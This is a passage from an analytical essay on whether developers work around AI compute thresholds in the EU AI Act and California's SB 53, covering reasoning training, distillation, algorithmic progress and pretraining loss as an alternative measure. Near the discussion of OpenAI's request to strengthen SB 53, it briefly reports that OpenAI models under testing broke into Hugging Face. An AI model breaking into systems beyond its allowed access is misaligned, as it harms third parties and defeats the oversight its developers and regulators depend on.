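
against a gain of 29. Even if longer answers produced half of that gain, the reasoning training added almost 30 times as much as the same amount of pre-training would have.

This undermines Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, made for the now-revoked American executive order, to leave fine-tuning out of the count until it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. Under the scaling law they used, a 2 percent fall in loss, the smallest they considered statistically significant, takes about 14.4 percent more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). The calculation assumes that an operation of fine-tuning improves a model as much as an operation of pre-training. On Epoch AI's estimate, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would have been too small to count under this proposal. The AI Act and California's law have no such minimum for a developer's own post-training,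 but they also give every operation the same weight.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient. In pre-training, the model predicts a token and immediately receives the right one. Ord estimates that it can learn at most about 16 bits from each token early on and about 3 bits for most of training. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a success-or-failure signal, which carries at most one bit. On tasks that take an agent a million tokens, that is at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

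An attempt yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 5 percent, this is 0.29 bits, because failure was already likely. The hardest problems, from which a model can learn the most, therefore give the least information per attempt.

Ord accepts that these are maximums and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit. Some information is also worth much more than the rest. For example, whether a proof works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment.

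Both arguments can be right, because Epoch AI measured test scores and Ord measured bits of information. The tests cover science and mathematics, the kinds of subjects developers chose for reasoning training. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning greatly improves a model in the areas it covers but does little elsewhere, whereas pre-training improves it at thousands of things that nobody had in mind. If so, that is somewhat reassuring for regulators who use compute as a proxy for general ability. But a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems is dangerous even if it is mediocre at everything else.

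Small amounts of extra training bring large gains only while developers still do little reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 5 percent of pre-training compute catches up in about seven months. After that, another tenfold increase in reasoning training would multiply the model's total compute by 5.5 and show up clearly in the official figure.

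### How much progress comes after pre-training?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more pre-training is the path to more capable models, just as evidence was growing that pre-training had reached its limits. OpenAI's figures up to late 2025 support this view of pre-training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024. That roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, though it was some months before o1 appeared.

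Pre-training progress then seems to have picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for the research organisation METR. On a scale where GPT-4o stands at 0.904, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own code, and thezvi reports that Ord thinks the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. If it is real, loss alone can't show how much of it came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

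In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that about half of the improvement in the best open models comes from outside pre-training. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on the Epoch index from the loss of the underlying pre-trained model and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 percent of the best open models' overall improvement of 13.3 points a year, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code instead of web pages. Ivanov cautions that it may not carry over to closed models, and the method can't distinguish better post-training from more of it.

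Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that techniques other than pre-training are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On that view, reinforcement learning multiplies what pre-training provides but cannot replace it. Epoch AI likewise notes that reasoning training works only on a strong pre-trained model. This would limit how far a developer could cut pre-training and make up the loss afterwards. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question, in which a laboratory gives the same reasoning training to models with very different amounts of pre-training and compares the results at equal cost.

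### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next, so from "The capital of Australia is Canberra" the model learns to make "Canberra" more likely. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 90 percent for "Canberra", 6 percent for "Sydney" and almost zero for "banana". The student adjusts its parameters to match all of these probabilities, so it learns more from each word. Developers can also have the teacher write out answers and train the student on that text.

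An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and that training it took 3 percent of the compute used for BERT. Leading companies now commonly use distillation because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

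Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, from a mixture of evidence, that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Their estimate covers distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained program guides a new one, which may eventually outperform it. In "reincarnation", developers use earlier programs to shorten the training of a new one.

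| Example | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA, taught by Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute |
| MiniLLM | 60 percent less compute for equal performance |
| Kickstarting | 9.6 times fewer training steps to match training from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier program, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

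These figures don't measure the same thing. A model that is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher hasn't necessarily used 7.5 times less compute, and it may also be less capable. To find the compute saving, researchers have to compare the student with an equally capable model trained without a teacher. MiniLLM's figure comes from such a comparison, and its 60 percent reduction in compute is only a 2.5-fold saving. Most of the models are also tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that none of the experiments was designed to measure savings of this kind, so "up to tenfold" is a rough upper figure.

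Reincarnation saves much less compute when the new program has to beat the old one than when it only has to match it. If large language models behave similarly, reuse mainly helps developers match an existing model with less compute.

### Whose computation counts?

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which operations are counted. Suppose the student has N parameters, the teacher has ten times as many, and both train on D tokens. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes two.

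| Computation | Operations | Running total, as a share of the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6ND | 10% |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 20ND | 43% |
| Training the teacher | 60ND | 143% |

In distillation, training the student alone took a tenth of the computation used to train the teacher. The reduction falls to 2.3-fold after adding the operations that produce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher's own training is also counted, the student took 43 percent more computation than the teacher.

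If training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the student's total could therefore be 5 × 10²⁴, 2.2 × 10²⁵ or 7.2 × 10²⁵. Only the lowest is under the EU threshold. The European Commission leaves out only the teacher's training, so it would count 2.2 × 10²⁵, provided that its rule on private training data covers probabilities as well as text.

It isn't obvious that each student's total should include all of the teacher's training. If ten students share a teacher, each could be assigned a tenth of that training, or 6ND, which would bring each student's total to 32ND. A developer that already sells the teacher would also have trained it anyway. Once the teacher exists, distillation reduces the computation needed for each student, but no laboratory can use it to build the first model at a new level of capability with less computation overall.

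When another company trained the teacher, the student's developer may never have had as much compute as that training used. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took compute equal to about 25 percent of phi-4's pre-training budget, which it calls an extreme case. Training GPT-4o took many times more, and that compute is not counted in phi-4's total. This helps explain why phi-4 scored above the trend for its compute.

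The Commission also leaves out the training of reward models, although Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A law could put duties on every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, whatever the student's own compute, but this would also catch students too weak to be dangerous. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for any model that reuses another, to 10²⁴ operations in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States. This is in effect an equivalence factor of ten, and it has the same weakness as the fixed factors that racing authorities applied to turbochargers, because the true advantage differs from model to model. For a student like MiniLLM, with a saving of 2.5 times, a factor of ten would be four times too harsh.

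### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained. In model expansion, the developer copies the small model's parameters into part of a bigger network, adds new ones, and continues training. The bigger model learns faster than one that starts from random parameters because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent. The top figure comes from an image classifier. The same method saved 39 percent on BERT and 60 percent on a small GPT model. Another method saved 45 percent on BERT but only 22.5 percent on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. For language models, these experiments suggest a saving of somewhere between a fifth and three-fifths, or a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. All of them used models trained with thousands of times less compute than those near the legal thresholds.

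Expansion leaves little computation out of the European count, because the developer has to include the original model's training. In one experiment, omitting that training would have lowered the total by only 1 percent. Expansion saves computation because training the expanded model takes fewer operations than training a large model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious. But since the saving is real, expansion could equally count as an ordinary improvement in training methods, and legislators don't normally write a separate multiplier for each of those.

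### Better methods

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. It includes better network designs, cleaner training data and better ways to adjust the parameters. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a result that took C operations takes

C / gᵗ

after t years. Ho and colleagues estimate g at about 6. That is uncertain. A more direct calculation in their appendix gave anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and they call it unreliable.

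EU legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The table shows how various rates of progress would have affected its compute threshold by December 2026, two and a half years later.

| Improvement per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Operations needed to match a 10²⁵ run of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 3.2 × 10²² |

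At a sixfold improvement a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves in less than five months. After two and a half years, developers could match a model trained at the original threshold with little more than 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The American figure of 10²⁶ dates from October 2023, and the same rate would bring its equivalent down to about 4 × 10²³.

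The rate may not hold for such small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If most improvements work like this, the number of operations needed for a capability that once took 10²⁵ falls more slowly than the table suggests. This pattern would also help a threshold keep models in the right order, since the developers with the largest runs would gain most from each new method.

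The estimate also overlaps with the other effects in this section. Ho and colleagues measure capability by benchmark scores, so reasoning training counts as algorithmic progress when it raises scores by more than its compute would predict. Distillation also counts if the teacher's compute is left out of the total. Multiplying a tenfold gain from distillation by a sixfold yearly gain from better methods would therefore count some gains twice.

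Progress seems to have stayed fast, judging by Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that better methods have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the company's 2026 models used at most 10²⁶ operations, only 2.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Anthropic has not said which ones, so the largest, Fable and Mythos, may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's post. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 improve models about as much as tripling the compute would.

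Kaplan goes further and thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its research. Laboratories would still need a great deal of computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Progress that needs no tax

British engines changed in a similar way under the horsepower tax. Makers adopted long, narrow cylinders in response to the tax, but engine pressures and speeds also rose in other countries. Makers everywhere wanted more power from an engine of a given size, and better fuel, metals and valves made this possible.

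Algorithmic progress is more like those higher pressures than the narrow cylinders. A sixfold improvement cuts the cost of a $70 million training run by about $58 million, which any developer would want with or without a threshold. The improvement is also useful on both sides of the threshold, whereas a two-litre turbocharged Ferrari made sense mainly in Italy. A better training method is worth as much to a company at 10²⁷ operations as to one at 9 × 10²⁴, and perhaps more.

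Legislators can respond to this kind of progress by lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold would no longer exempt universities and small firms. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million. If methods improved sixfold a year, a run of 1.1 × 10²³ operations would match it after two and a half years, and at the same rate that run costs about $80,000.

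## Have developers shifted because of the thresholds?

A developer that gets a strong model out of relatively few counted operations may have wanted to stay under a legal threshold, or may only have wanted to save money. The training totals look the same either way. There is good evidence that developers now get more capability from methods the thresholds count poorly, but very little evidence that the thresholds caused this shift.

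### Strong models with modest totals

The most direct evidence is Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the total includes post-training.

This doesn't fully settle how Anthropic counted, because the total may or may not include the compute other models used to write text for the training data. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of the models, Opus 4.8, may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the Opus figure probably excludes the compute used to train Mythos, as it would under the EU's rules.

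Anthropic was already training below 10²⁶ operations in early 2025. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $30 million buys about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although the exact figures are uncertain. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, the developer could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training while still spending $2 million on post-training.

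Those figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. The EU's count leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments, so the official figure can fall while a company uses more computation overall.

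Other companies' models also show a weaker link between training compute and rank. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best rival models. Tillman thinks compute used when models run, mainly for long reasoning, has probably sped up progress in general capabilities. The world's capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

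Some developers still train very large models. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at around $500 million. That would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the company had learned to use more post-training compute productively.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models it believed were above 10²⁵ operations. There is no reliable count for late 2026, at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, because most large developers keep their figures secret. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, so a count based on such estimates would probably include some models that are below the threshold.

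### Which came first?

| Date | Law | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order sets 10²⁶ for reporting | |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including 10²⁵ | |
| September 2024 | | OpenAI releases an early version of o1 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the executive order | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin | GPT-5 |
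| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| August 2026 | EU fines become possible | |

The first reasoning model appeared 11 months before the EU's duties began and more than 15 months before California's. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index had sped up before that model appeared, and progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete sped up in October 2024.

This order of events doesn't rule out the thresholds as a motive. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, and they knew both thresholds by the end of 2023. A company could have started work on reasoning models because it expected the legal duties.

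OpenAI probably did not shift because of the thresholds. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, when both thresholds were already public. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but it would have needed a very deep cut to fall below the EU threshold, since even GPT-4o used almost four times that amount. No American law with a threshold of 10²⁶ was in force when GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

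The American threshold ended in January 2025 and returned in California a year later. If it had held developers back, they should have trained larger models during the gap. Grok 4 came out then, and most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under 10²⁶, which would both fit that explanation. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed under 10²⁶ during the gap, when there was no American threshold to avoid. OpenAI must also have done most of GPT-4.5's training while the executive order applied, because the model came out only five weeks after the order ended.

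Car makers also built special models for countries that taxed displacement, as Ferrari did for Italy. No large AI developer appears to offer Europe a model trained with less compute than the one it sells elsewhere. Many developers already have smaller models that they could offer there without training a new one.

### What the companies say

No developer appears to have said publicly that it kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid legal duties, but this is only weak evidence that none has done so. Nvidia did explain that its A800 chip met the American government's test, because its customers needed to know that they could legally buy it. An AI developer has no similar reason to disclose that it stayed below a threshold, and doing so might draw the European Commission's attention to a model that the Commission could then designate.

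Developers and outside analysts give other reasons for the smaller runs. In Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, an extra dollar spent on post-training improved the model more than one spent on pre-training. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too many experiments, and too much data and time, when rivals were ahead of OpenAI in coding. Epoch AI does not list regulation as a reason, and it is unsure how much the lower cost of running a smaller model mattered.

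Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If GPT-5 had continued the earlier pattern of growth, its pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, and OpenAI would have been paying for a much larger version of an approach that had just disappointed it. Caputo had already given the limits of pre-training as a technical reason for the shift to reasoning.

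Like Kaplan, McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain in capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs instead of 10²⁶ for large developers since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

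It would be odd for a company to keep its models under 10²⁶ to escape the law and then ask legislators to lower the threshold to cover them. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic already does most of what the law requires, so a lower threshold would burden it little and might burden its rivals. But in that case, Anthropic also had little reason to redesign its models to avoid the law.

OpenAI has also asked for a stricter law. In August 2026 it proposed extending SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The month before, OpenAI models being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no disclosure duty applied.

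McCandlish blames the compute threshold for that gap. OpenAI's proposal suggests a different cause, since it would change which stages of development and which kinds of incident the law covers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports only that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot know other developers' training figures. The attack is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous model fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

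### Compliance against the cost of computing

In the redesign model, F is the cost a developer avoids by staying under the threshold. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of it for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a large developer employs 20 people on these duties at $300,000 each and spends another $4 million on outside testing. F would then be $10 million a year.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, it would spend $10 million, the assumed yearly cost of the duties, in a little over two hours. In Epoch AI's example of the cheaper training method, the developer saves $180 million on one model, or 18 times that yearly cost. A company would take that saving with or without a threshold.

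A large laboratory also saves less than the full $10 million by keeping one model under the threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definitions, under which a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model with enough computing of its own. A company that has crossed 10²⁶ once therefore remains a frontier developer even if it keeps its next ten models below. Because it would already have the staff and the safety plan, keeping those ten below would mainly spare it the public report that, according to the National Law Review, must accompany each new or substantially modified frontier model.

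Besides paying for staff and testing, a developer may have to reveal information it would rather keep from competitors, and it risks a fine if it makes a mistake. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a much larger risk for a big company. Neither law makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, a delay that could be expensive.

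Companies can also try to change the law, which may be cheaper than changing a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025) lists several ways legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold now has to do little more than publish a general transparency report, with no set standards for the safety work it describes, so its F in California is close to zero.

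### Developers just above the line

The largest laboratories have the weakest reason to redesign their training runs, because they would have to give up the most capability to get below a threshold, and complying with the duties is a tiny part of their costs. A company that plans a run slightly above the threshold has a stronger reason, since it would give up little capability and the duties would make up a larger share of its costs.

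The table shows three developers that consider cutting a training run to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. It assumes that the duties cost each of them $2 million a year and that 10²⁵ operations cost $7 million. The loss of capability is based on the older trend, in which GPQA Diamond scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Planned run | Cut needed | Points lost on GPQA Diamond | One year of duties, as a share of the training cost |
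|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 25% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 10²⁶ | 91% | 13 | 3% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 98% | 21 | 0.6% |

The first developer gives up a point and a half, which it might recover with slightly longer reasoning. In return, it saves about $2 million on training and avoids the duties. Some company in this position has very likely thought about the threshold. The French and German push for a higher EU threshold also suggests that some developers expect the duties to matter to them.

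DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the most obvious candidate for a model sized to stay under a threshold, because its pre-training used about 3 percent less compute than the EU threshold. But a company aiming to stay under it would have left more room for post-training. DeepSeek also has a strong reason to limit its compute regardless of the threshold, because American export controls restrict the chips it can buy.

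Companies that modify other developers' models face a separate threshold, set at a third of the original model's training compute. If the original used 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that had planned 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations of further training could cut that by 6 percent and avoid becoming the model's provider. It would then not have a provider's ordinary duties or, if the original carried systemic risk, the extra ones.

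Such a company would lose very little by making the cut. It usually wants a model that does one job well, such as writing code or answering customers, and it can stop training early without falling behind the frontier. Few companies come near a third, though, so this strong incentive may have applied to almost nobody. It is also even harder for outsiders to tell how much training companies add to other developers' models than how large a laboratory's own runs are.

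### Why a bunching test would fail today

Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, as economists have done for cars at the steps in fuel-economy rules. Ito and Sallee had data on well over a thousand car versions a year, with an official weight for each. There are far fewer large AI models, and for most of them the public has only estimates of the compute used.

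Suppose 60 models lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The band from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ would then hold about three of them. If five developers cut larger planned runs to fit into this band, it would hold eight. With exact compute figures, this would be a fairly strong result, because chance alone would put eight or more models there only about once in a hundred cases.

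Now suppose that the figures are outside estimates, typically wrong by a factor of 2. Only about 13 percent of the models that are really in the band would appear in it, and models from elsewhere would take the place of the rest. The five extra models would add

5 × 0.13 ≈ 0.6

to the count. The researcher would expect to see about 3.5 models instead of 3, and would find nothing, even though one developer in twelve had redesigned its model to avoid the law.

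This calculation treats errors in both directions as equally common. If outsiders usually guess too high, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, their estimates will tend to put a model that is just under a threshold above it. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold. After Anthropic's statement, he considered a quarter of that figure, 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Estimates for the biggest models vary about as widely. Nesov now uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5.0, while the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that models the size of Mythos could plausibly use 10²⁷.

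Developers' own figures would remove most of this error, but the Commission allows a 30 percent margin, which is wider than the band in the example. A total under California's rules may also differ from one under the EU's. And a developer that can't predict exactly how much post-training it will need may aim well below the threshold, which spreads out the cluster researchers are looking for.

A shortage of models just above the threshold would also be weak evidence that developers had shifted because of it. Training runs often grow in large jumps as a company moves to a bigger group of chips, so a gap can appear anywhere. Researchers would need to know how many runs of each size to expect without the law, and recent changes in training methods make past runs a poor basis for estimating this.

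Some people are asking developers to publish the missing figures. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know how much computing they used to train each model and could publish it now. McCandlish accepts that publishing such data brings a competitive disadvantage, but thinks the issue has become too important for Anthropic to keep its own figures secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories also report how they divide their computing between uses. That could show whether computing is moving from training that counts toward the thresholds to research that doesn't, though it would not give a total for each model.

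California's law may add some pressure, because it requires the department reviewing the definition of a frontier model to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders currently cannot verify whether most closed models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

If the Commission moves the 10²⁵ threshold, researchers will have a better test of whether developers respond to it. A new cluster of models below the new threshold, along with a fading cluster below the old one, would be hard to explain without the law, as it was for Japanese cars after 2009. Researchers would need accurate compute figures for models released before and after the move.

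## Would another measure be harder to get around?

Developers will also be able to work around any measure that replaces the present compute thresholds. How well a new measure works depends on whether developers can know its value before training, whether outsiders can check it, how closely it tracks danger, and what developers would substitute for the measured quantity.

| Measure | Available before training | Outside check | Link to danger | Likely substitution |
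|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute behind a model | Roughly | Hard where another company did part of the work | Loose | Better methods, inference |
| Compute, weighted for reuse and inference | Roughly | Needs details of the training method | Closer, until the factors go out of date | Methods the factors don't cover |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Needs the model and a shared test text | Close to general ability before post-training | Reinforcement learning |
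| Capability tests | No | Needs the model | Closest | Hidden or untested abilities |
| Research spending | Yes | Company accounts | Loose | Small or separate companies |
| Revenue | Yes | Company accounts | Very loose | Strong models that the company doesn't sell |

### Counting more of the computation

The smallest change would be to count more of the compute. In a Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues suggest counting compute by default if it feeds into the model, so that a new kind of training counts until officials exempt it. Developers could then no longer argue that a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning fall outside the European count.

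Legislators could go further and end the exemption for teacher models. In the earlier distillation example, that would raise a small model's total from 5 × 10²⁴ operations to 6.5 × 10²⁵. Weak student models would also cross the EU threshold, which a regulator could accept if a quick evaluation cleared them. The regulator would still need the teacher's compute figure, and the company that has it may compete with the student's developer.

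Counting the compute used in failed experiments would include the research that made the final training run efficient. But a company's experiments serve many models at once, so the total would reflect the company more than the model.

Pistillo and Villalobos prefer equivalence factors, which would, for example, make the threshold ten times lower for models that reuse another model. If inference can usually replace two orders of magnitude of training, as their estimates suggest, the matching factor is 100, which would lower the EU threshold to 10²³ operations for a model that reasons at length. Applying both factors to a reasoning model that had also learned from a teacher would lower its threshold to 10²². Such a model could be classed as posing a "systemic risk" while being below the Commission's 10²³ line for general-purpose models.

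A factor can be approximate if crossing the threshold leads only to a test. If it is four times too harsh, some developers run an unnecessary evaluation. But it has to be updated as the technique improves, and racing officials took years to raise their turbocharger factor from 1.4 to 1.7.

Toby Ord makes a narrower suggestion, which is to set a lower threshold only for models whose developers have prepared them for long reasoning. Nobody would then have to predict how much inference each user will buy, because the developer knows before release what it has trained the model to do. If reasoning models perform like ordinary models with ten times the training compute, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the matching EU threshold would be 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 and V4.1-Flash would both be above it.

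But a developer could release a plain model and leave the reasoning training to another company, whose work would probably stay under the Commission's one-third limit. Most leading models also now reason at length, so a special threshold for reasoning models would be close to a lower threshold for everyone.

### What pretraining loss measures

None of these repairs registers a better training method, which gets the same result from fewer operations. Pretraining loss does. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for each token in a test text gives

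loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here 2.15, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

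In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that laboratories use loss to decide when to slow down. The last two columns of this table give the loss in other forms.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

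Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, and expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

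This would be an industry standard rather than a law, but it has properties a legislator would want. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues that loss expresses broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Laboratories could therefore use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, considered it a much better guide than compute because so much recent progress has come from greater efficiency.

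### How soon would the limit apply?

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's released models to estimate when loss began falling faster, and found that the slope changed in February 2026. On those lines, loss fell almost twice as much in the nine months after the change as in the three years before.

The fit leaves out the unreleased model. If OpenAI improves on that model's 0.732 at the new rate of 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68. A limit in that range would either bind within months or have no effect for more than a year, depending on whether the acceleration lasts. Nine months of data from one company, measured on a small sample of code, aren't enough to tell whether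 it will.

机器之心 reports that METR puts the acceleration at about 4 to 10 times, and that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have not sped up as much. The gain in capability that comes with a given fall in loss therefore seems to have changed. If it can change within a year, a limit that looks safe when laboratories agree on it may prove too strict or too loose.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Faisal reports that Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test, so an unadjusted limit of 0.70 would have stopped it while allowing GPT-6.2 Astra.

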